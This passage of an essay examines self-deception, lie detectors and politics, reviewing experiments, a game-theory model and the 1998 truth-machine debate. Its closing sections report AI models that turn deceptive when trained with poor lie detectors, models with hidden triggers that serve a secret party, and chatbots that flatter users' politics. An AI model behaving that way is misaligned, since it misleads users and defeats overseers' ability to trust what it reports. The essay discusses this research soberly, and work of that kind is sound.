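Schwardmann and van der Weele tested Robert Trivers's hypothesis more directly in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2017) and published the results with a follow-up in 2019. In the main experiment, 288 people took an intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing interviewers face to face that they had scored in the top two of their group. Before any interviews, everyone privately estimated their own chance of being in the top two, and they were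 paid for accuracy.

Exactly half of the participants were in the top two, so a well-calibrated group would average 50%. People who weren't expecting an interview averaged 57.8%, and those expecting to persuade someone averaged 62.0%. This difference is fragile, because it is no longer statistically significant if one very pessimistic person in the control group is left out. But the follow-up, with 400 people, found a larger difference, 54.4% against 60.8%.

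The main experiment also tested whether confidence makes people more persuasive. Before the interviews, each contestant saw a coloured ball that correctly indicated, three times out of four, whether they were in the top two, so some became more confident by luck. Contestants then told each interviewer, in one sentence, how likely they thought they were to be in the top two. For each extra point of private confidence, interviewers' estimates rose by 0.32 points (95% interval 0.07 to 0.57).

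Among contestants who stated the same number, greater private confidence still helped, so part of the advantage came from something else, perhaps the face or voice, as Trivers's hypothesis predicts. The researchers judge that the stated number and these non-verbal signals mattered about equally. The benefit of self-deception was small, however. The prospect of an interview raised confidence by about 4 points, which would raise an interviewer's estimate by only 1.3. Contestants who saw a misleading ball were honestly mistaken rather than self-deceived, so this part of the experiment shows that sincere confidence persuades, whatever its source.

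### Stopping when the evidence looks good

People can also protect a useful belief by choosing when to stop gathering information. *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion* (Smith, Trivers and von Hippel, 2017) measured how people gathered information for a persuasive task. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, participants wrote about a man after watching short videos of his behaviour, and they could stop watching whenever they liked. Those with a financial reason to make him sound likeable stopped sooner if the first videos showed him behaving well. They came to like him more, and other people found their essays more convincing.

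Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern when people had to persuade others that they had done well on a test. Participants who expected to do this overestimated their scores, sought information in ways that brought them more positive feedback, and became more persuasive as their confidence rose. The effect on their beliefs was only about 0.11 standard deviations.

These experiments come closer than the debates to what the candidate might do. She could read reports on her housing law until she had found three favourable ones, then stop. Every report might be accurate, and she would never have to lie to herself.

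### Do poor lie detectors create enough pressure?

Trivers's hypothesis depends on a real risk of exposure, but people detect lies only about 54% of the time, so a conscious liar seems to run little extra risk. Self-deception would then have serious drawbacks while protecting against only a small risk.

Schwardmann and van der Weele reply in their published article that laboratory experiments may understate people's ability to detect lies, because in ordinary life the people we try to fool include spouses, recruiters and loan officers. A spouse can compare a story with years of experience of the person telling it, while a laboratory judge sees a stranger once. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) address lie detection as one of ten questions in *Reflections on self-deception*, a response to their critics, and conclude that none of the ten requires major changes to their theory.

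The theory can also hold if people are bad at detecting lies, because von Hippel and Trivers count saved mental effort and milder retaliation among the benefits of self-deception. But this makes the theory harder to test. If self-deception helps even when nobody can spot a liar, finding it in people whose audiences are bad at spotting lies does little to show whether the risk of detection caused it.

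Another criticism is that self-deceivers may not be convincing. *Protesting too much* (2011), a commentary on the theory, suggests that people who insist too strongly give away the truth they are denying. A detector or an alert voter might learn to recognize that insistence.

### When self-deceivers seemed less credible

Wright, Berry and colleagues found evidence against the idea that self-deceivers make better liars in *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*. They had 75 people, in groups of five, take turns defending opinions on subjects such as animal testing. On each turn, the speaker had to give either their real opinion or the opposite, and the others guessed which. The best liars and the best judges could win £50. Listeners were right 51.5% of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

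People who scored high on a self-deception questionnaire were less credible, whether they were lying or telling the truth (a correlation of about 0.26). They were also less confident when lying. But Trivers's hypothesis is about how easily lies can be told apart from true statements, and these people's lies were not detectably easier or harder to tell apart.

The result is weak for other reasons too. Wright and colleagues tested 20 correlations between five personality measures and four measures of performance. With that many tests, we would expect about one to look significant by chance, and two did. The questionnaire also measured a general tendency to see oneself favourably. Participants had to lie on cue about opinions they had just reported, so they had no time to persuade themselves that the lies were true.

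A classroom study, *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* (Lamba and Nityananda, 2014), points the other way. Students who overestimated their own performance tended to be overrated by their classmates. Overconfident students also predicted higher grades for others than those students received, so some may have expected high grades for everyone, though this pattern did not appear when students ranked one another. Neither study assigned self-deception at random, and the students weren't lying to anyone, so the interview experiment is better evidence than either.

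### Comfort, or a side effect of arguing

In Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiments, participants who expected to persuade someone were more overconfident than those who did not. Both groups had the same reasons to want a high score, so the comfort of a flattering belief can't explain the difference. The researchers also object, less convincingly, that if flattering beliefs persist because they feel good, this leaves open why natural selection would preserve a desire for comforting errors.

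In the main experiment, the average estimate was 7.8 points too high when participants expected no interview and 12 points too high when they expected one. The prospect of persuading someone accounts for about a third of those 12 points, and for about 60% of the overconfidence in the follow-up. Comfort could explain much of the rest, but these figures don't settle how much, because people who often have to impress others may remain overconfident in a laboratory even when they expect no interview.

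The psychologist Hugo Mercier has a different objection. He and Dan Sperber argue that people evolved to produce one-sided arguments because these persuade others, and that believing the arguments is a by-product. Mercier also told Scientific American that overconfidence may backfire in the long run. The debating study can't distinguish this account from Trivers's, since both predict that debaters will shift towards their assigned side. Debaters whose beliefs happened to fit that side scored slightly higher, but the evidence is too weak to establish a benefit.

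The two accounts differ on how better lie detection would affect self-deception. On Trivers's account, it should increase self-deception because liars would be more likely to be caught. On Mercier's, it would matter only if it changed how people prepared, for instance by making them rehearse one side more.

### What stronger detection might change

If weak detection makes self-deception of little use, strong detection could make it more useful. This is an inference from Trivers's hypothesis, and no experiment has confirmed it. A simple calculation shows the reasoning. Suppose the candidate gains *G* if voters accept her false claim and loses *L* if they decide she is lying. A detector flags a share *s* of lies and, by mistake, a share *f* of sincere statements. Coming to believe the claim costs her *C*, in effort and in bad decisions later. Believing it is better for her than lying if:

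(*s* − *f*)(*G* + *L*) > *C*

In the experiments behind the 54% figure, people disbelieved 48% of lies and 39% of true statements, so *s* − *f* is 0.09. A machine that is right 80% of the time on both would disbelieve 80% of lies and 20% of true statements, which makes *s* − *f* 0.60. The advantage of believing over lying is then nearly seven times as large, before subtracting any disadvantages of believing.

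The table shows what each choice is worth to her if *G* and *L* are both 10 and admitting that rents rose is worth 0.

| Who judges her | Lie | Believe the claim, at a cost of 3 | Believe the claim, at a cost of 8 | Admit the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.4 | −0.8 | −5.8 | 0 |
| Machine right 80% of the time | −6 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

She does best by lying to human judges, but with the machine, lying becomes her worst choice. She then does best by believing the claim if self-deception would do her little harm, and by telling the truth if it would do her more. The same machine could therefore lead people to be honest about matters where mistakes hurt them, such as their own finances, but to deceive themselves about a distant policy.

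The calculation assumes that she can believe what she likes, which the debaters' shift of 7 points does not establish. It also assumes that the machine treats a self-deceived speaker as sincere, which might not hold if Pinker is right that self-deceivers keep a hidden accurate belief. (Detection could also favour different politicians without changing anyone's beliefs.)

### An experiment on detection and private belief

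No published experiment seems to have varied a lie detector's accuracy and measured what people privately came to believe. In a third of the sessions of their main experiment, Schwardmann and van der Weele gave interviewers a three-minute lesson in spotting lies. Contestants didn't know about the lesson, so it couldn't have affected their self-deception. A fault in the random feedback also made the results of those sessions hard to interpret.

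Lu (2016), in *Adaptive Malleability of Memory*, came closer by varying whom people expected to deceive. In the first of two experiments, 152 students learned 30 words and expected to hide half of them from either a teacher or another student. Lu assumed that a teacher would be better at detecting deception. Some students then completed word fragments with whatever came to mind. Those expecting a teacher produced and recognized 21% of the words they had to hide and 32% of the words they didn't have to hide. Those expecting another student produced and recognized 28% and 29%, respectively. There was no such difference when students deliberately tried to remember the words.

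A second experiment, with 120 people, gave a similar result. This fits the idea that a more dangerous audience makes people hide information from themselves, but a teacher may also be more intimidating. Failing to think of a word is also very different from believing a falsehood.

A better experiment could give participants rent figures from 20 towns with the same housing law, where rents rose in 14. Researchers would offer everyone a bonus for persuading an audience that such laws usually lower rents, or a smaller payment for stating their honest opinion instead. They would randomly assign people to expect no lie detector, one that is right 55% of the time, or one that is right 90% of the time. No real machine is 90% accurate, so the researchers would have to stage a demonstration, as in the earlier experiments with sham machines.

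Participants would have a week to prepare, using a library of favourable and unfavourable articles, and the researchers would record which ones they opened. Just before speaking, they would privately predict how often rents rose in a new set of towns. The prize for accuracy would have to be large, since the debaters' payments barely penalized small exaggerations. Participants would also need good reason to trust that neither the audience nor the detector would see their predictions.

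If strong detection makes people honest, more people facing the 90% detector should choose to give their honest opinion, and their private predictions should match those of the other groups. If it makes them deceive themselves, they should open more favourable articles and predict fewer rent increases, even though they are paid for accuracy. Some people may respond one way and some the other, so the researchers should compare everyone assigned to each detector, including those who declined to make the false claim. They could also ask again a month later, because Lu suggests that hidden information may return once people no longer need to deceive anyone.

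The experiment would have to be large. If the better detector shifted beliefs by half as much as the debaters' assigned side did, or 0.13 SD, a standard rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group as:

16 / 0.13² ≈ 950

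## What a reliable lie detector for everyone would do to politics

Suppose anyone could buy a cheap device that reliably showed whether a speaker believed what they were saying. Present detectors are far less reliable, but people have argued about such a device since at least the 1990s. Some expect it to make lying in politics pointless, while others expect it to reward politicians who can believe whatever suits them.

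### The hopeful case

In an essay for the website Edge, the neuroscientist Sam Harris makes the hopeful case for reliable lie detectors. He thinks that lies sustain everything from frauds to genocides, and that deception may hinder cooperation even more than violence does. He imagines that once detectors are cheap and unobtrusive, they will be behind the panelling of every courtroom and boardroom. People would pass in and out of "zones of obligatory candor", and would miss the freedom to lie at a press conference no more than they now miss the freedom to undress in a restaurant.

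Harris thinks it would be enough for people to know that a detector would be running whenever the stakes were high. He accepts that the machines would make mistakes, but points out that judges and juries make them too, so even a small improvement would make trials fairer. This comparison works better for a trial than for a press conference, because a court hears other evidence and a convicted person can appeal.

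In most of Harris's examples, the liar knows the truth. A fund manager running a fraud knows that the money is gone, and a minister who took a bribe remembers taking it. Neither is likely to forget, so a detector could do a lot of good. But politicians also argue about what a policy did or will do, and they can talk themselves into a false belief about a policy's effect on rents much more easily than one about whether they took a bribe.

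Promises are a difficult case. George H. W. Bush promised in 1988 not to introduce new taxes, but later raised taxes. A detector could have shown voters whether he meant the promise when he made it, but not whether he would still mean it two years later.

### The "truth machine" debate of 1998

In December 1998, members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, discussed the lie detector in James Halperin's novel *The Truth Machine*. Damien Sullivan suggested that a world where nobody could lie would outcompete ours, partly because its markets would run more smoothly. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) thought this shallow. He wrote that things would obviously improve if the truth simply replaced every lie, but that one has to ask how people would adjust to being unable to lie.

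Hanson expected people to protect their sincere beliefs. Some politicians sincerely say that public schools are best for everyone but send their own children to private ones. If such a politician listened to a critic who pointed this out, he might lose the belief. He could then no longer tell voters what they want to hear without a truth machine exposing him. Hanson feared that people would first avoid such critics and then suppress them, perhaps violently, as countries at war suppress those who doubt the war.

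The first step is plausible, since people already avoid those who disagree with them. Suppression is more speculative because it takes power that most people don't have. But if Hanson is right about even the first step, a truth machine would harm everyone, not just the politicians who deceive themselves, because everyone would hear less criticism.

Another member, Eliezer Yudkowsky, later became known for warning about the dangers of AI. In *Truth machines*, Yudkowsky (1998) predicted that the device would strengthen whoever held power, so that democracies could enforce honesty and dictators could enforce obedience. Billy Brown (1998) thought dictators would gain more, because a ruler who knew exactly who was plotting could leave everyone else free enough to run a healthy market economy. Yudkowsky replied that a ruler who shot everyone with rebellious thoughts would have nobody left to do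 the work, and that one who waited for actual plans would eventually fall to a spontaneous uprising. But he conceded that a theocracy could use regular interrogations to fill its government and army with true believers.

Friedman also raises the grimmer possibility that lie detectors could make torture more effective. Torture is unreliable partly because victims say anything to make it stop, but a torturer with a lie detector could tell which answers the victim believed. The public might also object less, since the authorities could say that an innocent suspect can avoid torture just by saying he is innocent.

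Brown also objected to compulsory testing in principle, because someone who has to reveal their real opinion whenever anyone asks has lost a basic freedom. He thought monitoring everybody's thoughts would then be only a technical step away. Harris's zones would therefore need strict limits on who may ask what. Asking a minister about a contract is very different from asking a citizen how they voted, especially if that citizen hides their views out of fear.

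### Three different devices

The predictions depend on what the device compares a statement with. A fact checker would compare it with the facts, and a belief reader, the device in most of these arguments, would compare it with what the speaker consciously believes. A deep reader would also detect what speakers know but hide from themselves. The table shows how a perfect version of each would judge the candidate who says that her housing law lowered rents.

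| The candidate's situation | Fact checker | Belief reader | Deep reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is lying, and rents rose | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| She is lying, but rents actually fell | Passes | Flags | Flags |
| She deceives herself and keeps the accurate belief out of awareness | Flags | Passes | Flags |
| She deceives herself and has no accurate belief left | Flags | Passes | Passes |
| She has made an honest error | Flags | Passes | Passes |

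The third and fourth rows reflect the dispute between Pinker and Mele. A deep reader could catch every self-deceiver only if Pinker is right that they all keep an accurate belief somewhere in their minds.

The fact checker would catch every false claim but couldn't tell a liar from someone the statistics office had given the wrong table. It would help little with values or with forecasts that nobody can check yet. It would also miss self-deception that happens to lead to a true conclusion. Sleat's voter, who was right about the European Union but wrong about his own impartiality, would pass unless he claimed to have been impartial and the device had a record of what he had read.

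Yudkowsky proposed something close to a deep reader. He suspected that selection for lying was strong enough to give the brain special machinery for it, which a scanner could detect because the brain never evolved to hide it from scanners. He applied the same reasoning to self-deception and imagined an "unrationalization" device, which he wanted to arrive before the truth machine. If the device detected rationalizing instead of a hidden belief, it might catch even self-deceivers who no longer hold an accurate belief.

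Self-deception may not need a special mental mechanism. A candidate who stops reading after three favourable reports uses the same attention and memory as someone who stops for dinner.

A belief reader could also expose some self-deception if voters asked the right questions. The candidate may sincerely believe that rents fell, but she probably knows whether she read the reports to the contrary. Voters could ask her that, or whether she would accept an opponent's claim on equally thin evidence. *Are Disagreements Honest?* argues that people trust their own judgement over other people's on grounds they reject when others use them. These questions would not expose her self-deception if she had convinced herself that the unfavourable reports were worthless, but she would then have to defend that opinion.

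### A politician who always wants war

Politicians could also adjust to a lie detector by lying more. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Ederer and Min, 2022) models a politician who wants war whether or not it is justified, and voters who want it only when it is. The voters make the decision, but only the politician knows whether each war is justified. Before any case arises, the politician commits to a rule for how often to lie, and the voters know the rule.

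Suppose war is justified in 100 of 300 cases, and voters support a war if they think it is at least 50% likely to be justified. Without a detector, the politician does best by claiming that war is justified in all 100 cases where it is and in 100 of the 200 where it isn't. Voters know the claim is true half the time, which is just enough to win their support, so there are 200 wars, 100 of them unjustified.

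Suppose a device catches 25% of lies and never flags a true statement. If the politician still told 100 lies, the device would catch 25. That would leave 100 true claims and 75 undetected lies, so an unflagged claim would be true 57% of the time. This is more credibility than the politician needs, so he can lie more often. If he lies in 133 of the 200 unjustified cases, the device catches 33 lies, 100 get through, and there are 200 wars as before.

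This works until the device catches half of all lies. By then the politician is lying in every unjustified case and can't compensate for further improvements. In general, voters start to benefit when the share of lies caught exceeds:

1 − *μ*(1 − *t*) / (*t*(1 − *μ*))

Here *μ* is the share of cases in which war is justified, and *t* is how confident voters must be to support it. With *μ* at 1/3 and *t* at 1/2, the threshold is 1/2. If voters demanded 75% confidence, the threshold would be 5/6. More sceptical voters need a better device because the politician starts out lying to them less often, which leaves him more room to increase his lying.

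The table applies the formulas in the paper to the 300 cases.

| Share of lies caught | False claims that war is justified | Unjustified wars | All wars | Cases decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 25% | 133 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 75% | 187 | 60 | 160 | 240 |
| 100% | Makes no difference | 0 | 100 | 300 |

Up to the threshold, voters decide 200 of the 300 cases correctly, the same number as if they ignored the politician and never went to war. Above it, they decide more cases correctly, and with a perfect device they go to war only when it is justified.

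Above the threshold, the politician's best strategy includes lying that some justified wars are not justified. When the device catches 75% of lies, he does this in 53 of the 100 justified cases. The device exposes 40 of these lies, so voters learn that war is justified. The other 13 go undetected, and voters also hear 13 true statements that war is not justified. Since voters can't tell these apart, the chance that war is justified is again 50%, and they support it. It is hard to imagine a real politician arguing against a war in order to get it. But this strategy gains him only 10 more wars than always saying that war is justified, which would still get him 150.

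### What the result depends on

The model assumes that the politician keeps to an announced rule, which real politicians can't promise to do. Ederer and Min also study a politician who is bound by the rule only some of the time. With 25% of lies caught, their result holds if he is bound in at least a third of cases. If he is bound less often, voters would ignore him without a detector, and a better detector benefits both sides. They also cite Dziuda and Salas, who model speakers who aren't bound by any rule and find that detection does reduce lying. A politician with a long record may be somewhere in between, because voters can learn roughly how often to believe him.

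If the politician can stay silent, he can do as well as he would with no detector, however good it is. He stays silent whenever war is justified, and in as many other cases as he can while voters still respond to silence by supporting war. A real politician might do this by saying that all options are on the table. Harris's zones would therefore have to require answers as well as truthfulness.

Lie detection also becomes useless if there are at least three possible situations instead of two. The politician can then rely on statements that voters already know are not literally true, so voters learn nothing when a device flags them.

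If the device occasionally flags true statements as lies, there are slightly fewer wars, but voters are still no better off because some of the wars it prevents would have been justified.

Ederer and Min suggest that their model could explain why Donald Trump made more false claims as fact-checkers gave him more attention. This pattern is weak evidence for the model, since many other things changed during his presidency, and fact-checkers may have given him more attention partly because he was making more false claims.

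### Adding a politician who believes the claim

The model does not allow for self-deception. In it, a lie is a statement that differs from the facts, and the politician always knows the facts, so a fact checker and a belief reader would flag exactly the same statements. If a politician can believe something false, the two can flag different statements.

In the same 300 cases, suppose voters have a perfect belief reader, so lying is useless, but the politician sincerely convinces himself that war is justified in 100 of the 200 unjustified cases. The device passes 200 claims, half of them true, and the voters support all 200 wars. Self-deception gains him exactly what lying did when there was no detector, but it would gain him nothing if the voters had a perfect fact checker instead.

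He can deceive himself too often, however. If he convinced himself in all 200 unjustified cases, only a third of his claims would be true, and voters who knew this would stop supporting his wars. Unlike a liar, who can choose how often to lie, he probably can't choose how often to deceive himself, so he might easily go too far.

This limit on self-deception works only if voters track how often sincere politicians turn out to be wrong. Some voters seem to treat sincerity as a form of honesty. If they took passing the belief reader as a sign that a politician's claims were true, the most deluded politician would do best.

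### New beliefs or new politicians

Friedman points out that a detector of subjective truth would create opportunities for people who are good at believing what they want to believe, and that this talent could be especially valuable to politicians. Politicians already in office might learn to believe what they now only say, or voters might replace them with people who already believe it.

A reliable lie detector could lead voters to replace politicians or lead politicians to change their own beliefs, and the two are easy to confuse. Brown predicted that the truth machine would produce politicians who really believe whatever the majority believes, which could happen either way. Yudkowsky was describing replacement when he joked that fanatics, rationalizers and idiots would take the place of the lawyers in Congress. A reader commenting on Friedman's post combined the two, predicting that the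 people who rise fastest will be those best at making themselves sincerely believe things on demand.

Suppose 100 legislators say a housing law lowered rents when it didn't, and only 40 of them believe what they say. Voters get reliable lie detectors, vote out the 60 liars and replace them with people who sincerely make the same claim. All 100 legislators are now sincere, but the claim is still false and nobody has changed their mind.

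Politicians who don't believe a popular falsehood could be replaced in a single election by candidates who do, whereas the debaters who had to argue for an assigned side shifted their factual beliefs by only about 7 points. Replacement doesn't require self-deception, because many potential candidates will already hold a popular false belief. An experiment that follows individuals for a few weeks could therefore find no self-deception and still miss the detector's main effect on politics. To distinguish replacement from self-deception, researchers would have to record legislators' private beliefs before the detector arrived, then compare any changes in those who stayed with the beliefs of those who replaced the others.

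Voters could just as easily replace the 60 liars with people who admit that rents rose. The detector would show voters whom to distrust, but they would still have to choose among the sincere candidates.

Yudkowsky thought that even honest fanatics would be better than dishonest compromisers, and that debate might become more rational once each side had to admit that the other meant what it said. Hostility might well fall if people stopped assuming that their opponents were lying. But a liar knows the truth and can act on it. A minister who publicly claims that rents fell might quietly amend the law if she knows they rose, but has no reason to if she believes her own claim. Brown saw no way to settle the question without an experiment, though he expected the worst.

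The same problem could affect attempts to make AI systems honest. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that even if engineers could read an AI system's beliefs and ensure that it reported them accurately, a system that wrongly believed its dangerous plan was safe would pass. He argues that competition could favour systems that seem more benevolent than they are, even to themselves. This is an analogy with human evolution, not a finding about existing systems. Poor detectors can also backfire in training. Cundy (2025), in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, reports that models trained with accurate detectors became overwhelmingly honest, while those trained with poor ones gave deceptive responses more than 80% of the time.

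### AI advisers that check the claim itself

People who have deceived themselves can pass a lie detector because it tests only whether they believe what they say, not whether it is true. In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman says he expects AI advisers that can tell people what the evidence shows, even on questions that now divide them by party. He wasn't responding to the argument about self-deception, but his proposal is the best answer to it.

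Developers would train such an adviser to predict accurately, for example by giving it information up to a certain year and testing it on what happened next. They would then examine its internal workings to separate what it treats as true from what it might say to please someone. Each rival party could do this itself. If their advisers gave the same answers, voters would have good reason to trust them even without understanding the method. Shulman compares this to scientists of many religions agreeing on when the dinosaurs lived.

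Low cost also matters because it would let a watchdog check a billion claims. Anyone who misreported what honest advisers found would be as easy to catch as someone who published an arithmetic error. The advisers could even detect articles that mislead using only true statements, by testing whether readers come away with false beliefs about things that official statistics can settle. Shulman notes that even unreliable news outlets rarely invent their sources, because that is too easy to check. He hopes that advisers would make many other kinds of deception just as easy to expose.

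This would change what the candidate with the housing law gains from believing her claim. In the earlier calculation, a detector that was right 80% of the time made sincere belief worth 3 to her, if it cost her 3, and admitting the truth worth 0. Suppose that a share *a* of the voters who would have accepted her claim now reject it because an adviser says it is false. They don't think she is lying, so she pays no extra penalty. Believing the claim is then worth:

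0.8 × 10 × (1 − *a*) − 0.2 × 10 − 3 = 3 − 8*a*

Admitting the truth becomes her best choice once *a* exceeds 37.5%. The numbers are invented, but they show that advisers can make a convenient false belief hurt a candidate politically even if most voters ignore them. Advisers would also make the belief harder to keep, since the candidate could learn from her own phone that it was false.

### Who would trust the adviser

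People may not believe an AI adviser built by a company with its own interests. Shulman gives the example of asking ChatGPT how the government should regulate OpenAI and getting an answer that favours OpenAI. He thinks each political side needs people it trusts to build or audit the advisers. Conservatives who would dismiss ChatGPT might believe Grok, especially if it told them something they didn't want to hear.

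The experiment with warnings about ChatGPT suggests that distrust would weaken advisers without making them useless. Telling people that the chatbot leaned towards the party they opposed reduced its persuasive effect by about a quarter. But that was a single warning. If an adviser kept exposing a party's false claims, the party would have good reason to attack it every day.

Agreement between AI advisers also depends on every side wanting its adviser to be accurate. If one party trains its adviser to be loyal instead, voters will see the advisers disagree and may not know which is wrong. Shulman admits that people without technical skills could be unable to resolve the disagreement. He notes that scientists of all political persuasions can agree on something, such as the safety of a vaccine, without the public noticing the agreement or seeing why it deserves trust.

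On some questions, even an honest adviser would give only a probability. Shulman thinks this would still help, because partisans now tend to treat a claim that is 70% likely as either certain or impossible. But the candidate could accept the figure and sincerely bet on the 30% chance that the claim is false. The adviser and a belief reader could then show, at most, that she was optimistic.

### Who would control it

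Whoever builds an adviser could secretly make it favour them. Shulman worries about hidden triggers. A model with one behaves normally until it receives a particular code, then starts serving someone else's interests. He says buyers can't reliably find such triggers, much as foreign governments can't find every weakness in Windows. The change to Grok's instructions in May 2025 was far cruder and much easier to notice.

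*Technology and moral change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2022) discusses how lie detectors could affect trust. If people think a machine can detect lies, they have less need to trust one another, even if the machine doesn't work. But technologies that seem to remove the need for trust may only transfer that trust to the people who own or understand them. Voters would then have to trust the company that made the device instead of the candidate.

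Having several independent AI advisers offers some protection in a democracy, where each side can test the others' machines, but a government that allows only one adviser removes that protection. Shulman imagines a regime that scores people for loyalty and uses AI to raise their scores. If sincere believers in the party line score highest, the regime would both change people's beliefs and promote those who believe. Its future leaders would then be believers, who might make disastrous decisions based on beliefs the regime had created for its own convenience. Shulman suggests that companies refuse to supply such regimes, but acknowledges that the regimes could still use models that anyone can download.

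### Whether people would listen

Few people would buy a service that openly promised to lie to them. Shulman points out that even the Soviet party newspaper was called *Pravda*, which means "truth". But people also like news that flatters their side, so he expects companies to give them an excuse for choosing it. An AI adviser might reason normally about plumbing and computer code but treat the user's politics or religion as beyond question, and users could tell themselves that this protected their values. Many might never notice the bias, since people in the experiments with agreeable chatbots mistook flattery for neutrality.

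Shulman replies that advisers don't need to reach everyone. If 5% of voters took them seriously and changed their votes accordingly, the effect on elections could be enormous. This is true in a close race, where the candidate would have a strong reason to care about those voters. But in the calculation above, losing 5% of her audience would lower the value of her false belief only from 3 to 2.6, and she could safely ignore those voters in a district that her party always wins.

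Politicians would have reasons to consult an honest adviser even if their voters didn't. It could warn them that a policy was about to fail, and they could cite its advice when they had to make an unpopular decision. But if a politician knew the truth and told supporters something else, a belief reader would detect the lie. The two devices would therefore work better together than alone, because politicians would find it harder to remain ignorant of the truth or to hide it.

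A candidate could still escape both by never asking the adviser about rents. Voters with a belief reader could ask her whether she had checked, and she would have to admit that she hadn't. Whether she lost the election because of this would depend on whether the voters had checked for themselves.
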